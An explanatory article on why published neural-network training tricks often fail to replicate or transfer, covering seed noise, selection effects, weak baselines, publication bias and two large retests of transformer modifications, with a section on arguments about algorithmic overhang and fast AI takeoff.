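# Published training tricks that failed to replicate or transfer across settings

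## Training tricks, fair comparisons and the story of cheap wins found late

A training trick is a change to a neural network's architecture, optimizer, schedule or training procedure that is easy to adopt and, according to its inventors, improves results. Researchers have published hundreds of them. A typical paper trains one network with the trick and another with a baseline, the standard method, and reports that the trick reached a lower error, or the same error sooner. A few of these tricks went into almost every large model that followed. Most of the others lost some or all of their advantage when other researchers repeated the comparison in shared code, at a larger size, or with equal effort spent on the baseline.

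Which tricks replicate and transfer matters in practice to anyone who trains models. It also bears on an argument about the future of AI, in which some writers point to very simple tricks that were found late and infer that other simple improvements, perhaps very large ones, are still undiscovered.

### How training works

A neural network is a long formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function called the activation function. Without the activation function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication, so there would be no benefit to adding layers.

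Training starts from random weights. The program feeds a batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. A language model's loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The program then uses calculus to find the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Backpropagation does this efficiently by working from the output layer back to the input.

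The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into new weights. Plain gradient descent subtracts from each weight *w* a small multiple of its gradient *g*:

*w* ← *w* − η*g*

η is the learning rate. With a weight of 0.50, a gradient of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0.48. Many recipes add weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. With a decay strength of 0.01, the same step would subtract a further 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.50, or 0.0005. A schedule changes the learning rate during the run, usually raising it from near zero at the start and lowering it towards the end.

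AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, adapts the step size for each weight. It keeps a running average of the weight's recent gradients and divides it by their typical size, so a weight with small but steady gradients moves about as fast as other weights. It applies weight decay separately from this rescaling.

The learning rate, the decay strength and the shape of the schedule are hyperparameters, which a person or a search program sets before training instead of the network learning them from data. The usual way to choose them is to train repeatedly with different values and keep the best. The number of trial runs allowed is the tuning budget. Results also depend on the seed, the starting value for the random numbers that set the initial weights and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seeds end at slightly different losses, and this spread is called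 seed noise. A fair comparison gives the trick and the baseline the same tuning budget and repeats both over enough seeds to distinguish a real difference from seed noise.

### The parts of a transformer

Many of the tricks alter the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of near-identical blocks. In a common arrangement each block performs two updates on a token's list *x*:

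*x* ← *x* + Attention(Norm(*x*))

*x* ← *x* + FeedForward(Norm(*x*))

Attention lets tokens exchange information. For each token, the network computes how relevant the other tokens are (only the earlier ones in most language models) and mixes in their contents in proportion to that relevance. The feed-forward layer then processes each token on its own, with two matrix multiplications and an activation function between them. Normalization rescales the numbers to a standard size before attention and before the feed-forward layer, which keeps them from growing or shrinking as they pass through the stack. The "*x* +" at the front of each line is the residual connection. Because each operation adds to its input instead of replacing it, the gradient has a direct route back through dozens of blocks.

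Researchers can modify each part, usually with a few lines of code. They can swap the activation function, simplify the normalization or move it to after the addition, let several attention units share some of their weights, or multiply the residual connection by a learned constant.

### What can happen to a reported gain

A result replicates if the reported gain appears again under conditions close to the original. A gain transfers if it remains after a change of code, task, data, model size or tuning. Some invented cases show how a retest can turn out.

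Suppose a team reports that a new activation function lowers a language model's loss from 3.00 to 2.97. Other researchers download the code, keep the same data and settings, and train the old and new versions with ten seeds each. Both versions average 2.99, and single runs of either range from 2.97 to 3.01. The trick fails to replicate because it never lowered the loss. The original team had compared a lucky run of the new version with an ordinary run of the old one.

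A new training schedule might cut the error of a small image classifier from 6 percent to 5 percent, and everyone who reruns the experiment might get the same result. If the schedule makes no difference on a language model, the trick has replicated but has not transferred to language models.

Or suppose a paper reports that a new optimizer reaches AdamW's final loss in half the training steps, but AdamW's learning rate was copied from an older project. Another group tunes the learning rate of both optimizers, with twenty trial runs each, and finds that the new optimizer saves only 10 percent of the steps instead of 50 percent.

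People sometimes call all of these failures to replicate, but the difference matters in practice. An engineer should drop the activation function but would probably adopt the optimizer, provided that each step takes no more compute than before.

A hundredth of a point of loss is hard for an outsider to interpret and can't be compared directly with a percentage point of image error. Researchers often convert gains into a compute multiplier, also called a compute-equivalent gain, which is the training compute the baseline needs to reach a given performance divided by the compute needed with the trick. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in dollars in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). If a model that solves 40 percent of a set of coding tasks costs $10 million to train, and a new idea cuts the cost of an equally good model to $5 million, the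 idea is a 2x multiplier. The invented optimizer that needs 90 percent of the steps has a multiplier of about 1.1.

Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly finds such multipliers, most often small ones of around 1.2, sometimes around 2, and occasionally around 10. Small multipliers are useful because they compound. Ten independent tricks at 1.2 each would cut the compute needed about sixfold. But if each were really worth 1.05, the ten together would cut it by a factor of only about 1.6, so modest overestimates of individual tricks can compound into a large overestimate of the total saving. A multiplier can also change with scale. A trick might be worth 1.4 in a thousand-dollar experiment and 1.1 in a ten-million-dollar run, and the small experiment alone would not reveal the difference.

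### Simple ideas that took decades

The best-known recent account of late discoveries is *"Obvious" Insights Take Time*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with present methods would cause human extinction. On the supplement page, they imagine a programmer who reads about gradient descent, finds it simple and tries it out. The program would probably crash. Making gradient descent work on networks with multiple layers took several further ideas, and they pick out three that look trivial today.

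One such trick is to scale down the initial weights. Suppose each unit in a layer adds 1,000 inputs of typical size 1, each multiplied by a random weight of typical size 1. The sum then has a typical size of √1,000, or about 32. If we ignore the activation function, each further layer multiplies the numbers by 32 again, and after 26 layers they exceed the largest value that the usual 32-bit format can hold. Dividing all the initial weights by √1,000 keeps the numbers near 1 however many layers follow. Yudkowsky and Soares date this trick to six decades after neural networks were first proposed in 1943.

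Another is the choice of activation function. Early researchers used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x), and Yudkowsky and Soares grant that they had good reasons, since its outputs run smoothly from 0 to 1 and it has useful links to probability theory. But its slope never exceeds one quarter and is close to zero for large positive or negative inputs. Backpropagation multiplies these slopes layer by layer, so ten sigmoid layers shrink the gradient about a millionfold or more unless large weights make up for it. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope is 1 for every positive input. According to the DeepLearning.AI course lesson *Why is deep learning taking off*, switching from sigmoid to ReLU made gradient descent run much faster.

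Their remaining example is the idea that an optimizer should take larger steps where tiny gradients keep pointing the same way. To their knowledge, the idea first appeared in a 2012 proposal by Geoffrey Hinton, who had co-written the 1986 paper that popularized backpropagation. AdamW rescales each weight's step for the same purpose.

Yudkowsky and Soares call these "weirdly simple ideas to not invent for decades". They conclude that even when a problem is important and its solution is short, researchers may not find it within two years, or within twenty. They apply this lesson to the safety of superintelligent AI, which they think will also depend on insights. There, they don't expect researchers to have decades of harmless trial and error in which to find them.

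Yudkowsky and Soares stress how hard simple ideas are to find. Bram Cohen, who created the file-sharing system BitTorrent, uses the same material to make a bolder claim about how much one such idea would have helped if it had come early. In *There's Only One Idea In AI*, he describes a paper that someone could have written in 1995. It proposes a network with the same number of values at every layer, a square matrix of weights between one layer and the next, and ReLU after each multiplication. Cohen writes that this paper would have advanced the field "by decades".

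### From late discoveries to an overhang

Cohen's version leads to the idea of an algorithmic overhang, a stock of undiscovered or unused algorithmic improvements that would already work on existing hardware. Writers use different terms and definitions for this idea. *Computing Overhang*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes new algorithms that use existing computing power far more efficiently than old ones. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* has a narrower definition, in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. A commenter on lsusr's forum post *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang* observed that people use "hardware overhang" and "algorithmic overhang" for the same situation, and suggested "hardware-ahead-of-algorithms overhang" as a clearer name.

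As an example from outside neural networks, LessWrong cites a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Solving a benchmark production-planning problem became 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003, with better hardware accounting for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, remembers AI being in a similar state around 2011, when he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. He says the GPT-3 paper of 2020 reversed this for him, because a bigger computer was now enough to produce better models and better algorithms became a bonus.

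An overhang matters most to people who expect a fast takeoff, a jump from unimpressive AI to AI far beyond human ability within months or less. If the hardware already exists and only an idea is missing, the jump doesn't have to wait for more hardware to be built. *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2* (lsusr, 2021) considers data, hardware, software and theory as possible limits on progress, and concludes that the limit is theory. lsusr guesses, from "just gut instinct", that the core learning algorithm of the human brain would fit into a handful of scientific papers, and thinks a start-up could more likely than not use it to build a superintelligence on off-the-shelf chips.

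Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, gives the fullest argument. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects a new kind of learning algorithm that could reach human level with roughly one gaming graphics card, even for training. He thinks it would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence. One objection is that somebody would have found such an algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely break through suddenly when they could have done so many years before. But he says it does happen, citing wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and the theory of causal inference, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework. He relies more on the human cortex, which he regards as living proof that a powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.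 He uses the late, simple inventions to make it believable that thousands of capable people could have missed it.

A participant in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* restates the same inference in terms of human evolution: simple changes to chimpanzees made them much better at accumulating culture, so simple changes to neural networks should make those much more capable, and just as suddenly. A commenter under *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* accepts that such changes probably existed, but thinks the argument still has to show that human researchers would miss similar improvements even though, unlike evolution, they look for them on purpose.

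The supply of easy improvements also matters to people who don't expect a single leap. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a loop in which AI systems do AI research and improve their own software on a fixed stock of chips. Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In *Why a research ban?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that further breakthroughs could let people train powerful AI on consumer hardware. They would outlaw publishing new AI algorithms because "better algorithms are just as deadly as better hardware".

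All of these arguments depend on how often a simple idea turns out to be a large improvement. The scaled weights, the ReLU and the larger steps alone cannot be used to estimate this, because the people who tell the story chose them for having worked. An estimate would also require knowing how many equally simple ideas researchers tried and how many failed. Three successes in ten attempts would make further large wins a reasonable expectation, while three in several thousand would suggest a long and expensive search.

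## Why a reported gain can disappear: selection, noise and weak baselines

Suppose a lab tries 19 changes to a language model, none of which has any effect. It trains the model once with each change and scores the results on a set of benchmarks. The 19 scores still differ because of seed noise, and one is the highest. If the lab writes a paper about that change, it reports a gain that doesn't exist, even though nobody cheated and the code has no bugs.

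### The best of many useless tricks

The size of the false gain depends on the seed noise and the number of tricks. The standard deviation measures this noise and is roughly a run's typical distance from the average. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained the same baseline with three seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.0021 in its average benchmark accuracy. If noise follows a bell curve, the highest of 19 random draws lies on average 1.84 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 19 useless tricks will seem to raise accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points (1.84 × 0.0021 ≈ 0.004). The best of 100 would lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

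An ordinary significance test gives little protection when many tricks are tested. At the 5 percent level, a useless trick passes one time in twenty. If 19 useless tricks are tested independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^19, or about 62 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so each trick must pass at about 0.26 percent. But readers can apply this correction only if the paper mentions the other 18 tricks.

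The observed performance of a candidate picked for being the best is biased upwards, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024, *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*). A measured gain is the true gain plus noise, and the highest measurement tends to come from a run with lucky noise. If the true gains of different tricks vary as much as the noise does, and both follow bell curves, a retest would find only about half of the winner's lead over the average trick, even though the trick works and the first team did nothing wrong.

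Leaderboards, which rank models by benchmark score, have the same problem, because a model can lead partly by luck if the test happens to include tasks that suit it. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the 173 models again on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on that sample exceeded its score on the full set. After rescaling for sample size, they estimated that the top score of 79.2 percent was 0.9 percentage points too high. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Rises that small are weak evidence that a new leader is better than the previous one, though some of the seven may well have been.

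Selection also inflates reported gains when the search is automated. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), programs proposed changes to a language model system, scored them and kept the best, and they overestimated their progress. The paper recommends reporting a second score, from questions not used in the selection.

### How far apart identical runs can land

The winner's curse matters only if the noise is large compared with published gains, as it can be in image recognition. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard trained one small network with 10,000 different seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy averaged 90.02 percent with a standard deviation of 0.23. The worst seed reached 89.01 percent and the best 90.83, a gap that, according to Picard, computer-vision researchers widely treat as significant and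 selective conferences accept as an argument for publication. Longer training raised the average without removing the spread. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, 50 seeds per model still differed by up to about half a point. This range probably understates the noise, because every run started from the same pretrained weights.

Picard worries that computer vision as a field tries 10,000 seeds by accident, though no single author does so on purpose. The main conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, and reviewers favour the best results. Each author has also adjusted the code many times, and even an adjustment with no real effect gives a new random draw.

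Language model results also vary between runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a model with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of about 0.008 across five runs. The deviation was nearly as large when only the initial weights or only the order of the data changed. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) found that changing only the random seed could move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 percent in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, a common size in academic work. A typical small gain at that size is around 2 percent. Zhao and colleagues found a much smaller spread, at least partly because they averaged twelve benchmarks, which cancels some of the noise.

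*Loopback Transformer* (2026) compares a new architecture with the standard transformer, and at 191 million parameters the result depended on the seed. The new architecture's loss was 0.0047 lower with one seed, 0.0011 higher with another and 0.0064 lower with a third. At 374 million parameters, its loss was lower by 0.023 and 0.026 in two runs, which looks much more like a real difference. Noise is as likely to hurt a new method as to help it. In *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026), for example, the seed behind an earlier result turned out to be the worst of five. But a team that gets an unlucky run is less likely to write a paper about the method.

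In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues measured sources of noise separately on five tasks, from image recognition to predicting how protein fragments bind. For each source, they trained a network 200 times, varying only that source. The largest source was the choice of examples for training and testing. Changing the initial weights, the usual check in published work, produced less than half as much variance. Repeating the hyperparameter search with different random choices or slightly different ranges produced about as much variance as changing the initial weights. Overall, the noise was about as large as the typical improvement from one published record to the next.

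Bouthillier and colleagues then simulated how often researchers would reach the wrong conclusion. In one simulation, a researcher ran each method once and declared the new one better if it led by at least the size of a typical published improvement. This rule accepted about 10 percent of methods that were no better and missed about 75 percent of real improvements, defined here as methods that would beat the old one in at least three of four paired runs. They recommend counting how often the new method wins over many paired runs, which cut the misses to about 30 percent and the false alarms to about 5 percent. Because a single run misses so many real improvements, a retest in later sections that finds no gain from one run is weak evidence that a trick is useless.

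More seeds can't help if the benchmark itself favours one method. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) took the scores of about 55 models, mostly transformer variants, on the eight language tasks of the SuperGLUE benchmark. They ranked the models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Six different models came first on at least one set, and there were almost 60 different top-three rankings. A researcher who can choose the tasks therefore has another way to get a winning result, and a retest on other tasks may produce a different winner.

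### What share of positive reports is true

Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are good. The test has 80 percent power, meaning that it detects 80 of the 100 good ideas. It also passes 5 percent of the 900 useless ones, which is 45. Of the 125 positive results, 80 are true, or 64 percent. In general, if π is the share of ideas that are good, *p* the power and *f* the false-positive rate, then

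share true = π*p* / (π*p* + (1 − π)*f*)

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made this calculation famous in medicine and showed how bias makes the result worse. In machine learning, a badly tuned baseline is one such bias, because it makes a useless trick look like an improvement. If weak baselines raise the false-positive rate from 5 to 30 percent, 270 useless ideas pass instead of 45, and the share of passing ideas that really work falls to about 23 percent. Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If ten teams independently test every idea and each publishes only its successes, almost every good idea gets a positive report, but so do 40 percent of the useless ones.

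| Conditions | Good ideas reported (of 100) | Useless ideas reported (of 900) | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% power, 5% false positives | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Weak baselines, 30% false positives | 80 | 270 | 23% |
| Single runs, error rates from Bouthillier and colleagues | 25 | 90 | 22% |
| Ten teams per idea, only successes published | 100 | 361 | 22% |

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody knows what share of new training ideas is good, and the results depend heavily on that share. If half were good, 73 percent of the reported gains in the weak-baseline case would be real, instead of 23 percent.

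Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but called Ioannidis's proof partly circular. His assumptions about bias meant that even good studies provided little evidence, so his pessimistic conclusion followed from those assumptions. The same applies to the 30 percent above. It shows what weak baselines would do if they were that common, but only retests can show how common they are.

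Another difficulty is that the formula sorts ideas into true and false. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* examines this simplification. Almost any change to a network has at least a small effect, so a "good" training trick has to be one whose gain exceeds a chosen threshold. Fewer tricks will meet a threshold of 10 percent of compute than one of 1 percent.

### When one method gets more tuning

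Baselines are often weak because researchers tuned them less carefully than the new method. Suppose two equally good methods each average 80 percent accuracy with randomly chosen hyperparameters, with a standard deviation of one point between trial runs. A team makes 50 trial runs of its own method and five of the baseline, and keeps the best of each. If the results follow a bell curve, the expected best is 82.2 percent for the team's method and 81.2 percent for the baseline, so the team's method appears to be one point better.

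If *F*(*v*) is the chance that one trial run scores no higher than *v*, the chance that the best of *k* runs scores no higher than *v* is *F*(*v*)^*k*. In the example, a single run has an 84 percent chance of scoring 81 percent or lower. The chance that every run does so is 42 percent for five runs and less than 1 in 5,000 for 50 runs.

Unlike a gain from seed luck, this gain may well replicate, because some of the 50 settings really are better than others. Anyone who reruns the published code with the better settings may get the same one-point lead until somebody tunes the baseline too.

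Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, used the formula to draw a curve of expected best performance against tuning budget from existing trial runs. On one task, classifying the sentiment of sentences, logistic regression, a simple statistical model, outperformed a neural network for budgets below ten trials. The neural network did better with larger budgets, so a paper could truthfully report either as the winner. On another task, the budget needed to match published results ranged from two trials for a simple word-overlap baseline to 20 for the newly proposed model. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, found that this method tends to underestimate the curve, and derived an unbiased version. The expected best still rises with the number of trials after their correction.

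Giving each method the same number of trials is fairer, but the choice of search range can still bias the comparison. Dodge and colleagues point out that people have often used years of experience to narrow the range for a popular method, which helps the baseline. A new optimizer that contains a simpler one as a special case can still lose to it if the search never reaches the right settings.

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) gives an example of misplaced credit in language modelling. A series of papers had reported progress from increasingly complex architectures. When Gábor Melis and colleagues tuned the competing models on equal terms, the best results came from the LSTM, a network design that had hardly changed since 1997. Lipton and Steinhardt partly blame reviewers for rewarding technical novelty more than careful tuning. They also criticize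 papers that introduce several changes at once without an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its contribution. Readers of such papers sometimes copy every change when only one produced the gain. The essay relies on selected examples, including some from Lipton and Steinhardt's own papers, so it can't show how common these faults are.

### Small errors in loss, large errors in compute

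For language models, a small mistake in measuring loss can become a large mistake in the compute multiplier. Loss falls very slowly as compute grows. A common approximation is

*L* ∝ *C*^(−α)

where *L* is the loss, *C* the training compute and α a small number. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, cite estimates of α as low as 0.05. For small changes, the percentage change in compute is the percentage change in loss divided by α. A 2 percent change in loss therefore corresponds to 2 / 0.05, or about 40 percent in compute. The exact figure for a 2 percent reduction is higher, since 0.98^(−20) is about 1.5.

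If a poor learning rate leaves the baseline's loss 2 percent too high, a useless trick will look like a 1.5x compute multiplier. Seed noise can also make a useless trick look like an improvement. If a model has a loss of 3.00 and a seed standard deviation of 0.008, the best of 19 useless tricks will seem to lower the loss by about 0.015, or half a percent, which converts into a multiplier of 1.1. That is half of the 20 percent saving that Amodei gives as typical of the small improvements companies find. The conversion depends on α, and with α at 0.1 the same half percent would equal a saving of only about 5 percent of compute.

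### What papers leave out

Readers could correct for much of this if papers reported how many runs and trials lay behind each result, but most papers in the years that surveys cover did not. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a leading conference on language processing. About three quarters gave at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10 percent gave the number of trials, and only 10 percent gave any information about the spread of scores. Trosten's *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research* examines ten highly cited computer-vision papers from 2016 to 2020. None reported the uncertainty of its results or tested whether the gain was statistically significant. Only one person judged this tiny sample, but it includes the five most cited papers from the field's top conference in those years.

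*Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* (Bouthillier and Varoquaux, 2020) covered two of the main machine-learning conferences. Most respondents with experimental papers said they had tuned their baselines, and a typical study reported four results per model. This counts against the idea that researchers usually leave the baseline untuned. But between half and two thirds of those surveyed didn't reply, and those who tuned their baselines may not have tuned them as thoroughly as their own methods. Almost half of those who tuned did so by hand, which makes it hard to compare the effort spent on the baseline with the effort spent on the new method. Four runs are also too few to detect small gains.

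If nobody publishes the failures, the literature in the example of 1,000 ideas would contain 125 successes and no sign of the other 875 attempts. Readers can't correct for the number of tests, and averaging the published results doesn't help, because the unlucky runs that would balance the lucky ones are missing. Other teams may also spend time retrying ideas that have already failed, and each new attempt gives a useless idea another chance to pass, as in the ten-team row of the table. Anyone who adds up published gains to forecast future progress will start from numbers that are too high.

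*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) collects evidence on how strong this filter can be. One review it cites, by Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim, covered 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. In 93 percent of them, the machine learning method was claimed to beat traditional numerical methods, and 79 percent of those claims relied on weak baselines. In psychology, some journals offer Registered Reports, in which they agree to publish a study whatever it finds. In one comparison, 96 percent of ordinary papers had positive results, compared with 44 percent of Registered Reports. Some of that gap may exist because researchers choose the format for riskier hypotheses, so it doesn't directly measure how many failures go unpublished.

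## Transformer modifications retested in one codebase

A single team can avoid many of these problems by rebuilding a large number of published tricks in the same code, training each with the same data and settings, and comparing them all with one standard model. Two teams did this for the transformer, one in 2021 and one in 2026. Both concluded that most of the tricks don't improve the model, though their evidence is much stronger for some tricks than for others.

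### The 2021 retest

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, asked why the most widely used models contained few of the many changes to the transformer that researchers had proposed in its first three years. Perhaps the original design was already close to perfect, or the changes helped only in the settings where their inventors had tested them.

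The team, mostly at Google, reimplemented more than 40 Transformer modifications in the code behind T5, a Google language model from 2019. The baseline had 223 million parameters, with 12 layers in the encoder, which reads the input text, and 12 in the decoder, which writes the output. It already improved on the 2017 Transformer by normalizing before each operation instead of after it and by using a better method of encoding token positions. With a few exceptions, each variant kept the baseline's hyperparameters and roughly matched either its parameter count or its number of operations.

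The team pretrained each model on about 34 billion tokens of web text, then trained it further (fine-tuned it) on the SuperGLUE language tasks, summarization and answering questions from memory. They also trained each design from scratch to translate English into German. To measure seed noise, they ran the first eighth of pretraining five times for every variant. The baseline's loss at that point averaged 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

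| Variant | Parameters | Steps per second | Final pretraining loss | SuperGLUE | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 223M | 3.50 | 1.838 | 71.7 | 26.6 |
| SwiGLU | 223M | 3.53 | 1.789 | 76.0 | 27.0 |
| GeGLU | 223M | 3.55 | 1.792 | 76.0 | 26.9 |
| RMSNorm | 223M | 3.68 | 1.821 | 75.5 | 27.1 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 232M | 2.24 | 1.821 | 76.8 | 26.8 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,100M | 3.18 | 1.758 | 75.4 | 26.8 |
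| Evolved Transformer | 217M | 3.09 | 1.863 | 73.7 | 26.6 |
| Transparent attention | 223M | 3.33 | 1.874 | 54.3 | 26.8 |
| Dynamic convolution | 257M | 2.65 | 2.047 | 58.3 | 17.0 |
| Universal Transformer | 84M | 0.88 | 2.053 | 70.1 | 23.9 |

Narang and colleagues report results for 51 variants, 15 of which finished pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline. They found that the significant improvements came from minor changes, changes that made the model larger or slower, or changes developed in the same codebase.

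The minor changes included RMSNorm and the gated feed-forward layers GeGLU and SwiGLU. RMSNorm is a simplified normalization that also made training about 5 percent faster. A gated layer multiplies its input by two weight matrices, passes one of the products through an activation function, and multiplies the two results element by element. GeGLU and SwiGLU differ only in the activation function. A gated layer without any activation function reached a loss of 1.798, nearly as low as SwiGLU's 1.789, so most of the gain came from multiplying the two products.

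A mixture of softmaxes, which combines several predictions of the next word, lowered the loss but made training 36 percent slower. The Switch Transformer, which holds many alternative feed-forward layers and sends each token to one of them, had the lowest loss of all the models tested. It used about as many operations per token as the baseline but five times as many parameters.

The Switch Transformer, an earlier mixture-of-experts design and the Synthesizer, which adds attention patterns that don't depend on comparing pairs of tokens, also came from the same codebase. Noam Shazeer, William Fedus and Yi Tay had helped invent these methods and then helped retest them. Inventors who work in a codebase can adjust a trick to its details, so this pattern fits the idea that gains depend on the implementation. Knowing the code was not enough, however. Zhenzhong Lan, another member of the team, had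 proposed sharing weights between layers, and every version of this raised the loss.

Transparent attention shows that a reported gain can be real but not transfer. Its inventors designed it for translation, and in the retest it scored slightly above the baseline on that task. After pretraining and fine-tuning, however, it scored 17 points below the baseline on SuperGLUE.

The SuperGLUE scores may be unreliable because each comes from a single fine-tuned model. Four variants traded depth against width, two deeper than the baseline and two shallower, and all four beat it by 1.9 to 4.8 points. There is no obvious reason why both changes would help, so the baseline probably had an unlucky run. In all, 28 of the 51 variants beat it on SuperGLUE, which on its own would suggest that most modifications help. The loss is better evidence here, since it varied little between seeds for most variants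 in the repeated short runs.

A variant can fail to beat the baseline and still be useful. The Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the encoder, had a higher loss than the baseline but used about a sixth of the operations. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for someone who needs a model that uses less compute. The retest shows only that the Funnel Transformer doesn't improve quality at a fixed parameter count.

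Narang and colleagues also considered whether they had reimplemented the methods incorrectly. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct. This makes widespread bugs less likely, but the inventors of most variants did not check the code.

### A second round at 1.2 and 3 billion parameters

In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues at Tencent published a similar test of mostly newer tricks in models five to thirteen times as large. They count 20 modifications, but that includes the baseline, so they tested 19. They curated the set rather than sampling it at random. The baseline was a decoder-only model that followed the design of Meta's Llama models. It already contained SwiGLU and RMSNorm, so the new tricks had to improve on a model that used two of the winners from 2021.

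The models with 1.2 billion parameters all trained on the same 23 billion tokens, with the same optimizer settings and almost exactly the same amount of computation. Zhao and colleagues compared the models' average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. The baseline scored 48.3 percent, and the table gives each variant's difference from that score in percentage points.

| Variant | What it does | 1.2B | 3B |
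|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick (altered formula) | Sets small attention weights to zero | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| HybridNorm | Normalizes after the feed-forward layer | +0.7 | diverged |
| QK-Norm | Normalizes the vectors that attention compares | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalizes before and after each operation | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| ReLU² | Squares the output of the ReLU | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Selective Attention | Reduces attention to distracting tokens | +0.4 | +1.1 |
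| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Combines two changes | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Gated attention + QK-Norm | Adds a gate to the output of attention | +0.3 | not run |
| Softmax cap | Limits extreme attention scores | +0.2 | not run |
| Selective Attention + QK-Norm | Combines two changes | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| Value residual | Reuses information from the first layer | +0.2 | not run |
| GeGLU | Replaces SwiGLU's activation function | +0.1 | not run |
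| DenseFormer | Averages the outputs of earlier layers | −0.2 | not run |
| Differential attention | Subtracts one attention pattern from another | −0.5 | not run |
| LayerScale | Starts each layer's contribution near zero | −0.9 | not run |
| Hyper-Connections (reduced) | Adds a second residual stream | −2.0 | diverged |
| Attention residuals | Weights earlier layers by learned relevance | −6.1 | −6.7 |
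| Scalable-Softmax | Sharpens attention in longer texts | −6.2 | diverged |
| Sigmoid attention (altered formula) | Weights each token independently | −16.1 | −18.0 |

Of the 19 variants, six beat the baseline by more than twice its seed noise of 0.21 points, six trailed it by more than that, and the other seven were within that margin. After a Bonferroni correction for 19 tests, only Softpick and HybridNorm remained significantly better than the baseline, and five of the six trailing variants remained significantly worse.

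These tests treat the noise as known, but three baseline runs give only a rough estimate of it. Zhao and colleagues also ran Softpick with three seeds, and its worst run beat the best baseline run. Comparing the two sets of runs directly gives a p-value of 0.0053, which rises to about 0.10 after the same correction and is no longer significant. Softpick's lead is therefore probably real but less certain than the earlier corrected result suggests. HybridNorm has only one run at this size. The paper is also inconsistent about whether changing the seed changed the order of the training data. If the order stayed the same, the measured noise excludes variation from data order.

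The team then trained the baseline and 12 of the variants at 3 billion parameters without changing the settings. HybridNorm diverged with all three seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of 44,000, so bad luck is an unlikely cause. A lower learning rate might have prevented this, but the study's design ruled out changing individual recipes.

All seven promising variants that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. These results are weaker evidence than seven independent ones would be, because they are all measured against a single baseline run. If that run scored half a point too low by chance, all seven gains are half a point too high. Chance probably doesn't explain the gains entirely, since even the smallest is more than four times the standard deviation at 1.2 billion parameters. But nobody measured the noise at 3 billion, and the team didn't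 include a variant with no apparent effect, whose score would have helped to check the baseline.

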